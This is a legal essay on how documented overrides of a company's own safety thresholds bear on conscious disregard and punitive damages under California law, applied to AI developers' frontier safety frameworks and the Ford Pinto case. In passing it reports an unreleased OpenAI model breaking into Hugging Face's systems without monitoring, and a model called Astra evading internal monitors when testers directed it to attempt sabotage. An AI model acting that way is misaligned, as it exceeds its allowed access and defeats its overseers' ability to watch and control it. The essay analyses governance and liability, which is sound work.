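# Documented overrides of a company's own safety thresholds as evidence of conscious disregard

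## Negligence, conscious disregard and punitive damages

A documented override is a company's recorded decision to pass a safety threshold it set for itself without the safeguard it had promised for that point. If someone is harmed, the legal question is whether this record can prove that the company consciously disregarded the danger. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face this question. The largest of them publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds of capability or risk for their models and specify the safeguard, review or halt that each threshold requires. The law that would decide the question is much older than AI and is mostly state law. California's matters most because several of these companies have their headquarters there.

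An injured person who wins a civil case normally receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. Punitive damages are a further sum meant to punish the defendant and deter others. American courts have awarded them since 1784, when a South Carolina court punished a doctor who had put Spanish fly, an irritant, into the plaintiff's wine as a practical joke (Mabry, 1997, *Warning! The Manufacturer of This Product May Have Engaged in Cover-Ups*). They remain uncommon. Ordinary carelessness does not usually justify them, and a plaintiff generally has to prove something about the defendant's state of mind, which is why internal records matter so much in these cases.

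### From negligence to intent

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, distinguishes degrees of fault. The standard definitions come from the Restatements of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes these summaries of the law mainly for courts, which may adopt their wording or ignore it.

If a gas tank rated for ten bar bursts because the plant's operator forgot to read the gauge, the neighbors can sue for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Under the Third Restatement, a court deciding what care was reasonable looks mainly at how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and how burdensome the precaution would have been. The neighbors do not have to prove what the operator was thinking, because someone who never noticed a danger is still negligent if a careful person would have noticed it.

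In California, gross negligence is a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. A plant that ran for years with no gauge might qualify. Evidence that the managers knew of the danger would help the neighbors' claim but is not required.

Awareness becomes relevant when the claim is recklessness. Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained*, a page on one of California's standard jury instructions, reproduces the definition in section 500 of the Second Restatement. It covers a person who acts "knowing or having reason to know of facts" that would lead a reasonable person to see an unreasonable risk of physical harm, and the risk must be substantially greater than the kind that makes conduct merely negligent. A plant manager who reads twelve bar on the gauge, understands the danger and goes home is reckless. The definition also covers a manager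 who reads twelve bar but doesn't understand the danger, because it requires only that a reasonable person would have understood it.

The Third Restatement defines recklessness differently. The defendant must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position, and the burden of the precaution must be so small relative to the risk that failing to take it shows indifference. A manager who leaves a dangerous tank alone when a five-dollar valve would fix it therefore looks more reckless than one who would have to shut down for a year. Courts have not applied either definition consistently. Rapp's *The Wreckage of Recklessness* describes a concept that has escaped precise judicial interpretation for two hundred years. A reader of case law has to check each time whether a judge who writes "reckless" means that the defendant knew of the risk or only should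 have known.

Intent is the highest level of fault. In *Guieb v. Guieb* (2025), the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court adopted the Third Restatement's definition, under which a person intends a harm if they act with the purpose of causing it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Statistical certainty is not enough. A carmaker that sells a million cars knows that some of its customers will die in them, but courts do not conclude from that knowledge alone that it intended the deaths.

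Most California punitive damages claims against manufacturers depend on conscious disregard, a state of mind between recklessness in its looser sense and intent. The defendant must actually have known of the danger but need not have wanted anyone to get hurt.

### Section 3294 and the *Taylor* test

Under California's Civil Code section 3294, a plaintiff whose claim does not arise from a contract can recover punitive damages by proving "oppression, fraud, or malice". Fraud includes the deliberate concealment of a material fact, so it can apply where a company misled people about a danger. Malice is the usual ground in cases about dangerous products. The statute defines it as either conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury or "despicable conduct" that the defendant carries on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others".

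The leading explanation of conscious disregard comes from a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979). The complaint alleged that the defendant, Clair Stille, was an alcoholic with repeated drunk-driving convictions and an earlier serious crash. It also alleged that he had nonetheless taken a job that involved transporting alcoholic drinks, and was drinking while driving when he hit the plaintiff's car. Stille argued that punitive damages required an allegation that he meant to hurt somebody. The trial judge agreed and struck out the claim for punitive damages.

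The Supreme Court reinstated the punitive damages claim. The majority held that a plaintiff who relies on conscious disregard must establish both that the defendant knew the "probable dangerous consequences" of what he was doing and that he made a willful, deliberate choice not to prevent them. The decision concerned only what a plaintiff has to allege, and no jury had yet found that Stille acted with malice.

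How likely harm must be to count as "probable" is less clear than the wording suggests. Most drunk drives end without a crash, yet the majority thought that anyone who gets drunk knowing that he must drive afterwards can be said to consciously disregard others' safety. Chief Justice Bird, dissenting in part, thought this went too far. Earlier cases had found malice where the defendant knew that harm was substantially certain or at least highly probable, and she thought that a person who drives home after wine at dinner may be reckless but is not malicious. She contrasted that driver with a company that markets a dangerous drug widely without proper warnings, and so knows that injury will probably result.

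The majority wrote that "routine negligent or even reckless disobedience of traffic laws" would not ordinarily justify punitive damages. It also relied on *Searle*, a 1975 Court of Appeal decision in which the judges accepted conscious disregard as a form of malice but refused to treat recklessness alone as sufficient. This limit matters for overrides because traffic laws are safety rules with the force of law, yet a driver who recklessly breaks one does not ordinarily owe punitive damages.

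In 1987, after *Taylor*, the legislature made punitive damages harder to win by raising the burden of proof to clear and convincing evidence and adding the words "willful" and "despicable" to the definition of malice. The California Supreme Court settled the effect of both words in *College Hospital Inc. v. Superior Court (Crowell)* (1994). Adding "willful" arguably just brought the statute into line with *Taylor*, but "despicable" was a new limit on awards, and the court gave the word its ordinary meaning of base, vile or contemptible. A plaintiff who proves only willful and conscious disregard therefore can no longer recover punitive damages. Courts applied a less demanding test to older awards, including the one against Ford over the Pinto that the California Court of Appeal upheld in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981).

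*College Hospital* also gives an example of conduct that falls short of malice. The hospital's chief administrator had heard third-hand that a colleague might be involved with a patient. The administrator confronted the colleague, accepted his firm denial, warned him about the conduct expected of managers and took no further action. The patient and her husband argued that accepting the denial without an investigation was malicious. The court ruled against them as a matter of law because there was no evidence that the administrator knew of a sexual or harmful relationship. An executive who handles a warning badly may well be careless, but under section 3294 the plaintiff has to show what the executive knew.

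A California jury can award compensation if it finds the plaintiff's account more likely true than not, but it must find the account highly probable to conclude that the company acted with malice. If a document could equally well be a serious warning or an engineer's routine caution, the jury could reasonably award compensation based on it and refuse punitive damages.

### Whose state of mind counts

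A corporation knows things only through the people who work for it, so a court has to decide which of them to look at. For compensation almost any employee will do, since an employer pays for the wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. Punitive damages are different. Since 1980, section 3294 has required proof that an officer, a director or a "managing agent" of the corporation committed the malicious act, authorized it or ratified it, which means knowingly approving it afterwards. (There is a further route, for an employer that knew an employee was unfit and employed him or her in conscious disregard of others' safety, and it too depends on the knowledge of someone at that level.)

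Officers and directors are easy to identify, but lower courts disagreed about who counts as a managing agent until the California Supreme Court decided *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999). Thomas White, who worked in a convenience store, testified at a former manager's unemployment hearing. A zone manager then fired him, and the stated reason was that he had not paid for a soda. A jury awarded $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The company argued that a zone manager's motives could not be attributed to it.

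The court rejected the view that anyone with the power to hire and fire is a managing agent, since that would make punitive damages available in most employment cases. The term covers employees who exercise substantial independent authority and judgment, so that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. The legislative history supported this intermediate reading. The state Senate's draft had named only "senior executive officer or officers", the Assembly's had covered any agent in a managerial capacity, and a conference committee settled on the present wording. White still kept the award, because the zone manager ran eight stores with at least sixty-five employees and her superiors left most of their management to her.

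Later decisions depend on whether the employee had power over policy. The law firm Proskauer's *CRST, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2017) reports that a trucking company's fleet manager did not qualify as a managing agent because the manager had no authority to establish or change policy. Tyson & Mendes' *Rogue Mid-Level Manager Exposes Company to Punitive Damages in Colucci v. T-Mobile* describes a district manager who did qualify. He had skipped the company's progressive discipline policy to dismiss a store manager, then testified that he had discretion to depart from such policies as circumstances required. The Court of Appeal treated that discretion as a form of policymaking and upheld punitive damages, though it cut them from $4 million to about $1.5 million because the original award was constitutionally excessive. This may be the most useful managing-agent case for overrides, since the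 manager's state of mind was attributed to the company largely because he had the power to set its policy aside.

Plaintiffs also lose because they cannot show who made the decision. Tyson & Mendes' *$15 Million Punitive Damages Award Vacated in Asbestos Injury Case* reports that the Court of Appeal threw out the award in *Morgan v. J-M Manufacturing*, a 2021 asbestos case. A plaintiff may sometimes ask a jury to infer that knowledge of a danger reached the people who set policy. The *Morgan* plaintiffs could not support that inference because they had offered no evidence about how management made its decisions, as the appellate firm Horvitz & Levy explains. Arguing that management ratified the conduct does not avoid the problem, because the California Supreme Court held in *College Hospital* that ratification requires actual knowledge of the conduct and of its outrageous nature.

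### How other states differ

Hawaiʻi now has a looser mental-state standard for punitive damages than California. In *Guieb*, one of two brothers who owned a chain of muffler shops took over the most profitable shop for his own company. The trial judge kept punitive damages from the jury. The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court held that this was an error and adopted a new rule from a draft of the Third Restatement. The plaintiff must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant intended harm, recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of harm, or otherwise acted in an outrageous or malicious manner. Recklessness is therefore enough. The American Law Institute's *Supreme Court of Hawai’i Adopts Draft § 39 of the Restatement* (2025) explains that the last category also covers outrageous conduct by someone who acted with neither intent nor recklessness.

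Other states may follow. Members of the American Law Institute approved the finished remedies volume of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, including its standards for punitive damages, on May 18, 2026, according to the institute's announcement. The volume does not bind courts, and in California the wording of section 3294 would be an obstacle to adopting those standards.

Some states cap the amount of punitive damages. Mabry lists several caps as they stood in 1996, including twice the compensatory award in Connecticut and three times in Florida. Washington State courts award punitive damages only where a statute expressly allows them. A dispute over which state's law applies can therefore determine whether a plaintiff has a punitive claim.

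### Breaking one's own rules

A company that overrides its own safety threshold breaks a rule it wrote for itself, and American courts usually let a jury hear about such a breach. The policy is evidence that the company foresaw the danger and thought the precaution workable, and both points bear on what reasonable care required. But the breach alone does not prove negligence, because the test is what a reasonable company would have done, and a company may hold itself to a stricter rule than the law does. If every lapse from that rule were automatically negligence, the company would be worse off than a rival that had written no rule.

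Standards from outside a company carry more weight than its own. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat the breach of a protective statute as powerful or conclusive evidence of it. Overriding a company's own threshold is therefore stronger evidence against it once its competitors have adopted the same threshold.

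Punitive damages require knowledge of the danger as well as negligence, and breaking a rule does not by itself prove that knowledge. In an older decision on willful misconduct, the California Supreme Court endorsed the view that merely failing to perform a statutory duty "amounts only to simple negligence". Willful misconduct required actual knowledge of the peril, or something the law treats as equivalent, and a conscious failure to avert it. If merely breaching a duty the legislature imposed shows only negligence, it is hard to see how breaching a duty the company imposed on itself could show more.

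Rule-breaking can still be persuasive evidence of what someone knew. The Justia page quotes *Fenimore*, a 2016 appellate decision about a facility for elderly and dependent patients. The court wrote that a jury may see "knowingly flouting staffing regulations" as part of a cost-cutting practice, and so as different in kind from simple negligence. The conduct differed because the facility allegedly knew it was breaking the rules and had a motive for doing so.

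The California Court of Appeal's *Siva v. General Tire & Rubber Co* (1983) is the closest of these cases to an override, because the rules in it were the company's own written safety specifications. Workers at a General Tire plant in Los Angeles had repaired a damaged heavy-equipment tire. The specifications, which matched industry practice, allowed them to cut away at most 30 percent of the tire's ply rating, or between three and four layers. They cut away seven of its eight layers, then covered the hole with a three-and-a-half-inch patch where the job needed an eight-inch one. One expert called the tire a "time bomb". It exploded while Michael Siva, a General Tire service worker, was inflating it, and left him with serious permanent injuries.

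The court held that the workers had consciously disregarded the danger. They had no discretion to exceed the written standards, however, so they were not managing agents and their state of mind was not the company's. The award survived because of the plant manager. General Tire had stated that it inspected every tire and wrote a report before repairing it, whereas the manager testified that no report was available for this one. Several workers had seen the repairs. From this, the court reasoned, a jury could conclude that the manager knew how bad the damage was and that the plant had "an implicit local policy to disregard General's written standards", and tacit approval of that sort was ratification. (The majority in *White* later cited *Siva* as a case of no punitive damages, which is true of the reasoning about the workers but not of the result.)

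*Siva* predates the 1987 amendments, so the jury did not have to find the conduct despicable or to reach its finding by clear and convincing evidence. The jury also had to infer the manager's approval from a missing report and conflicting testimony. A signed override would document the approval, but the plaintiff would still have to prove what the signer believed was likely to happen.

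## What an override of a safety threshold is in AI developers' frameworks

General Tire's specifications set a numerical limit on how much of a tire its workers could cut away, so removing seven of eight layers clearly exceeded it. AI companies' safety thresholds are rarely that exact. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine contain conditions for halting a release. But applying most of the thresholds takes judgment, companies revise them often, and some frameworks let the company relax its own requirements, so it can be hard to tell whether an override has happened.

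An override, strictly defined, meets four conditions. The company has concluded that its model reached the threshold. The framework in force at the time requires a safeguard, a review or a halt. The company has not met that requirement. Someone with the authority to stop the work knows all this and lets it continue. If any of these conditions is missing, the plaintiff has a different and usually weaker case.

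### A hypothetical release

Larkfield is an imaginary AI company in California. Its framework has a threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Larkfield may release such a model only if a filter blocks requests for help with attacks and outside testers have tried for 200 hours to get past the filter and failed.

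In March a new model passes the hacking test, which means it has the dangerous ability. The new filter won't be ready for another six weeks, but Larkfield releases the model anyway behind an older filter, which the testers got past in nine hours. The chief executive signs a two-page memo giving her reasons: a rival released a comparable model in February, the old filter stops most attempts, and the new one will follow in May. In April an extortion gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, and several patients suffer serious injuries because their treatment comes too late.

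All four parts of an override are present, and the memo documents them.

### Five ways past a threshold

In this account, Larkfield went ahead without the required safeguard. No other way of bypassing a threshold is clearer evidence of a deliberate choice, because the company cannot plausibly claim that it misread its rule or missed the test result. It can still dispute what it knew about the danger. Conscious disregard depends on what the chief executive believed would happen, and she may have thought the 200-hour requirement was far too cautious.

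Now suppose that Larkfield's framework had an exception clause that allowed a weaker filter if a rival had released a comparable model without a strong one. The release would be just as deliberate, but Larkfield would have followed its framework as long as it met the clause's conditions. Lawyers would then argue about whether the rival's model was really comparable, whether Larkfield checked, and whether it announced the change if required. If Larkfield skipped a condition, the clause would not cover the release, and Larkfield would have overridden its threshold. Even if it used the clause properly, there would be a record that it knew its model had reached the threshold and released it with less protection than it normally required.

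Larkfield might instead have rewritten the threshold in January, before the test, to cover only models that can attack power grids. It would then have had nothing to override in March. Rewriting a threshold is deliberate and usually well documented, but it is a decision about a rule, and companies can have good reasons for it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has several examples. In its first framework, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it turned this into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the capability, at the level specified, called for those safeguards. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated research so that a model no longer crosses it merely by keeping AI progress steady when progress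 would otherwise have slowed.

Edits like these may well reflect a better understanding of the risk, and their timing is probably the best evidence of whether they do. An edit made a year before any model comes near the threshold suggests that the developer has learned something, but one made a week after worrying test results suggests that it is trying to evade the threshold.

Reclassifying a result leaves the most room for honest disagreement. Larkfield's staff could have decided that the March test didn't count because its target systems were not really "well-protected". Capability tests are imperfect, and frameworks generally leave the final reading to judgment. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, according to its public version history (Anthropic, 2026). It also acknowledged that ruling the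 threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. To use such a classification as proof of malice, a plaintiff would have to show that the people who approved it did not believe it. An email in which the test team objected would help the plaintiff, while real disagreement among the experts would help the company.

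Finally, a company can cross a threshold without deciding to. Perhaps Larkfield's test ran late, nobody told the release team, and the model shipped with the old filter by default. There is then no record of a deliberate choice, and the plaintiff probably has only a negligence case unless someone senior knew about the lapse and tolerated it, as the jury inferred in *Siva*.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell gradual drift from a deliberate decision. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a danger is close to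 the opposite of consciously disregarding it. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes the company's choice to focus monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, rather than apply it to every training run and every use of a model with tools. Someone presumably set that scope, and a plaintiff would want to know who did and what they had been told. Neither account establishes that OpenAI's framework required monitoring of that model, so the lack of monitoring may not have breached the framework.

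When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal, disclosed the lapses and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. If a company finds a lapse and leaves it alone, what began as drift becomes a decision.

### OpenAI: a competitor clause with conditions

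When OpenAI classified a new model in September 2026, it applied the cybersecurity threshold in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025. It had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework. Version 2 covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The hospital attack in the Larkfield example would fall well below that, although a model able to cause severe harm can also cause lesser harm.

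Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention.

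For models with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own, before large-scale internal use. But its description of the risk refers to such a model "in conjunction with" an ability to carry out long tasks without direction, which leaves it unclear whether a model without that ability needs the safeguards. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about this kind of ambiguity.

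The exception clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim. Larkfield's memo would not satisfy such a clause, because it mentions a rival's model but does not compare the two companies' safeguards, and Larkfield announced nothing. In court, the memo would mainly be evidence of a commercial motive.

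When OpenAI's internal safety committee judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not apply the exception clause's conditions to that step. A company could therefore treat a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to find its own sufficient, without recording that it had relaxed anything.

The word "sufficiently" is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objected that the text on safeguards generally doesn't specify a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Vague wording makes it harder to prove that a company knew it was breaking its own rule.

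OpenAI's handling of its Astra model illustrates the difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet new security controls and let the rest continue. It also paused some of its training, for two weeks in one case and longer in others. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold and that the company's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. By then it had restarted a large training run. It released Astra on September 3.

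A strict reader could argue that the work that continued in August was an override because the framework called for a complete halt. Version 2 contained no Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI could answer that "cannot rule out" is different from reaching the threshold, and that it was specifying and applying the safeguards as it went. It would be difficult to prove from this record that anyone knowingly broke a rule, but there is much better evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to attempt certain kinds of sabotage.

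OpenAI must also keep internal records. Staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards and the risk that remains with them in place. The company also documents the safety committee's decision and reasoning. For major releases, it publishes the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for going ahead, although it may summarize or redact them.

### Anthropic: the February 2026 change

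Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under that commitment, going ahead without those protections would clearly have been an override.

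On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment. It said that overall risk depends on what every developer does, and that if one company paused while others with weak protections continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The change came two weeks after Anthropic said how difficult the research threshold had become to rule out. A plaintiff's lawyer would certainly point to the timing, but it doesn't prove a connection, and Anthropic's stated reason concerns its competitors rather than any particular test.

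The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, one threshold covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for simpler weapons, extended to more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make even well-resourced groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that standard would probably require much better security against theft.

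Anthropic's framework does not require the company to meet its own recommendation, so releasing a model that falls short of it is not an override.

After the change, a plaintiff could no longer point to a broken promise to pause, but might have a signed account of what Anthropic knew and why it went ahead. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report discussing whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether the company meets the recommended standards. It must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic may depart from the protections it describes in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports noteworthy departures.

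Anthropic still commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve models that cross its automated-research threshold:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

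If a rival released a powerful model with weak safeguards, OpenAI would have to invoke an exception under its framework and announce it, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay would not arise, so it would have no exception to invoke. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its models add little to a high level of industry-wide risk, its policy requires it to analyze how its capabilities and protections compare with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also remains free to pause in other circumstances, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

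### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's ordinary test for acceptable risk can take competitors' models into account. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model externally, the company must judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. It may consider whether other publicly available models are similarly capable and less well protected. If they are, the company reasons, its own release probably adds little risk.

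Google DeepMind's framework also recommends a level of security against model theft for each threshold. The company can likewise accept less if its measures match those that other developers apply to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the model openly outweigh the risks. It doesn't have to say publicly that it has relied on either ground. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities.

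Under this framework, Larkfield's executives could have argued that they were applying the ordinary test. But they would still have needed a safety case, and a two-page memo is unlikely to qualify as one.

Google DeepMind's framework also allows the company to change some thresholds after a test. It sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level as an early warning. If a model crosses one but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may adjust the alert threshold. This could be sensible recalibration, but it also lets the company move a threshold because a model crossed it, and a jury would want to see the reasons in writing.

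Other developers' promises vary widely in strength. In the passages that METR quoted in December 2025, Meta committed to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. A decision to continue would be an override on almost any reading. Amazon promised that its development team would apply "appropriate safeguards" once evaluations showed that a model had crossed a threshold, which leaves room to argue about what was appropriate. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. xAI said that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, so a decision not to use them would be hard to call an override.

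A plaintiff also has to identify which document the conduct breached, because conduct that breaches one of a company's frameworks may be consistent with another. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also handles statutory requirements in separate compliance frameworks.

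### Who signs

Plaintiffs who seek punitive damages often struggle to show that an officer, director or managing agent knew of the danger. AI developers' frameworks may make this easier, because some specify who must approve a risky release.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, which company leadership appoints | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |
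| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report and gather feedback on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board receives the decision, and must approve it if the comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, and external ones as needed | An "appropriate governance function" | Corporate governance bodies review updates to the framework |

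At OpenAI, the chief executive's responsibilities explicitly include accepting any remaining risk. A plaintiff with a signed decision would not have to trace how a warning was passed up through the company, something the plaintiffs in *Morgan* could not do. If the chief executive delegates the decision, the company might argue that the delegate is just an employee, but that argument looks weak after *White* and *Colucci*. Someone who can accept a risk of severe harm on the company's behalf, or set aside its safety policy, exercises substantial authority over that policy.

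Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would be a strong candidate for managing agent even without the chief executive's signature. The officer oversees the policy, approves development and deployment decisions, and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. When a decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky, it also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. The people at the top then know firsthand the reasons for going ahead.

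Google DeepMind's framework does not identify the members of its "governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, called the new governance section "thin". A plaintiff could ask for the names after suing, but would start with less information than a plaintiff suing OpenAI or Anthropic.

A signature shows who made the decision, and the accompanying documents may show what that person knew. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends the company's leadership its recommendations, its rationale and a description of the risks. Anthropic's chief executive receives the internal feedback on a Risk Report, including criticism of its methods, and at least 200 employees receive the full report and could testify about it. A chief executive who approved a release after reading a specific warning is in a worse position than one whose experts said the safeguards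 were adequate. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the advisory group's participation. That would leave fewer warnings on record, although a jury might question why the chief executive did not ask for the group's advice.

These procedures help a plaintiff only if the decision reaches senior executives. Larkfield's chief executive signed the memo because everyone agreed that the model had crossed the threshold. If the test team had reclassified the result in March, or nobody had noticed it, the company might have released the model without her learning that there was a decision to make.

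## The Ford Pinto: what the company's records proved

Ford's decision to sell the Pinto reached its senior executives, and the resulting lawsuit is probably the best-known American case in which a jury punished a manufacturer for selling a product despite its own test results. On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto, a small, cheap hatchback, on a California freeway when it stalled in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In February 1978, after a six-month trial, a jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages.

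The main public account of the evidence is the 1981 opinion in which the California Court of Appeal upheld a much smaller award. The opinion gives little space to Ford's version, because a court reviewing a jury's verdict has to resolve conflicts in the evidence in favor of the side that won. For example, Ford had argued that the Galaxie was going so fast that the tank would have ruptured wherever the designers had put it. The opinion puts the speed at impact at 28 to 37 miles per hour, the version that favored Grimshaw.

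### The tests and the fixes

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968 and wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Ford rushed the project, and the stylists set the car's shape before the engineers had done their usual preliminary work. The styling required a gas tank behind the rear axle, where the car had only 9 or 10 inches of space to crumple in a crash. The differential, a set of gears in a metal housing with exposed bolt heads, was just ahead of the tank.

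Ford crash-tested several prototypes and two production cars, partly to see whether the Pinto would meet a proposed federal rule. The rule would require cars built in 1972 to hit a fixed barrier at 20 miles per hour without spilling much fuel, and cars built from January 1973 to do the same at 30. The Pinto failed at about 21. When a moving barrier struck prototypes from behind at that speed, it drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. When a production Pinto hit a fixed barrier, the filler neck tore away and a bolt head punctured the tank. In at least one test, fuel entered the driver's compartment through seams that had split open.

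The engineers also tested modified cars, and these did better. A rubber bladder inside the tank prevented leaks at 21 miles per hour, two steel reinforcing members got a Pinto through a 20-mile-per-hour test, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31. The California Court of Appeal listed what each change would have cost:

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Cross-members in the rear structure | $1.80 |
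| Rear axle with a smooth differential housing | $2.10 |
| Shield between the differential and the tank | $2.35 |
| Side members in the rear structure | $2.40 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Rubber "flak suit" around the tank | $4.00 |
| Tank within a tank, placed over the axle | $5.08 to $5.79 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Tank over the axle with a protective barrier | $9.95 |

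Ford could have combined the reinforced structure, smooth axle, better bumper and extra crush space for $15.30, less than 1 percent of the target price. On the evidence the court accepted, that package would have kept the tank safe if a car the size of the Galaxie hit it at 34 to 38 miles per hour, and it would probably have saved Gray.

Some of these fixes were more realistic than others. Gary Schwartz, a UCLA law professor and the leading critic of the popular Pinto story, reviewed the trial record for *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He found that no production car had yet used a bladder or a tank within a tank, and that witnesses disagreed about whether a bladder was feasible in the early 1970s. He thought trunk space and American custom best explained why the tank was behind the axle. But he could find no comparable excuse for leaving out the bumper, the smooth differential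 and the reinforcements, which together cost about $9. He conceded that it was plausible that Ford rejected them to save money, knowing that this would increase the chance of deaths.

### How the plaintiffs proved what executives knew

Unlike the plaintiffs in *Morgan*, Grimshaw's lawyers had a great deal of evidence about how management made its decisions. The engineers responsible for each component signed off to their supervisors, and approval passed up the chain to two vice presidents, Robert Alexander and Harold MacDonald, and finally to Lee Iacocca, who had conceived the car. The crash-test results went up the same chain, as the engineer who later ran the testing program admitted while testifying for Ford.

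The most important witness was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had been in charge of the crash tests. He testified that the highest level of management approved production knowing that the tank could rupture at low speed, that people could burn to death, and that repairs would cost very little. He said they did so to save money by omitting or delaying the repairs. He also described conversations as early as 1968 or 1969 in which two engineers worried about the fuel system and complained that management would not change the design if it cost anything.

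Ford tried to discredit Copp. He said the company had forced him into early retirement in 1976 for speaking out about safety, while Ford said the reasons were unexplained absences and poor work. The California Court of Appeal held that the jury could hear about the dismissal, partly because it helped to show management's attitude to safety. One of the three judges declined to join that part of the opinion.

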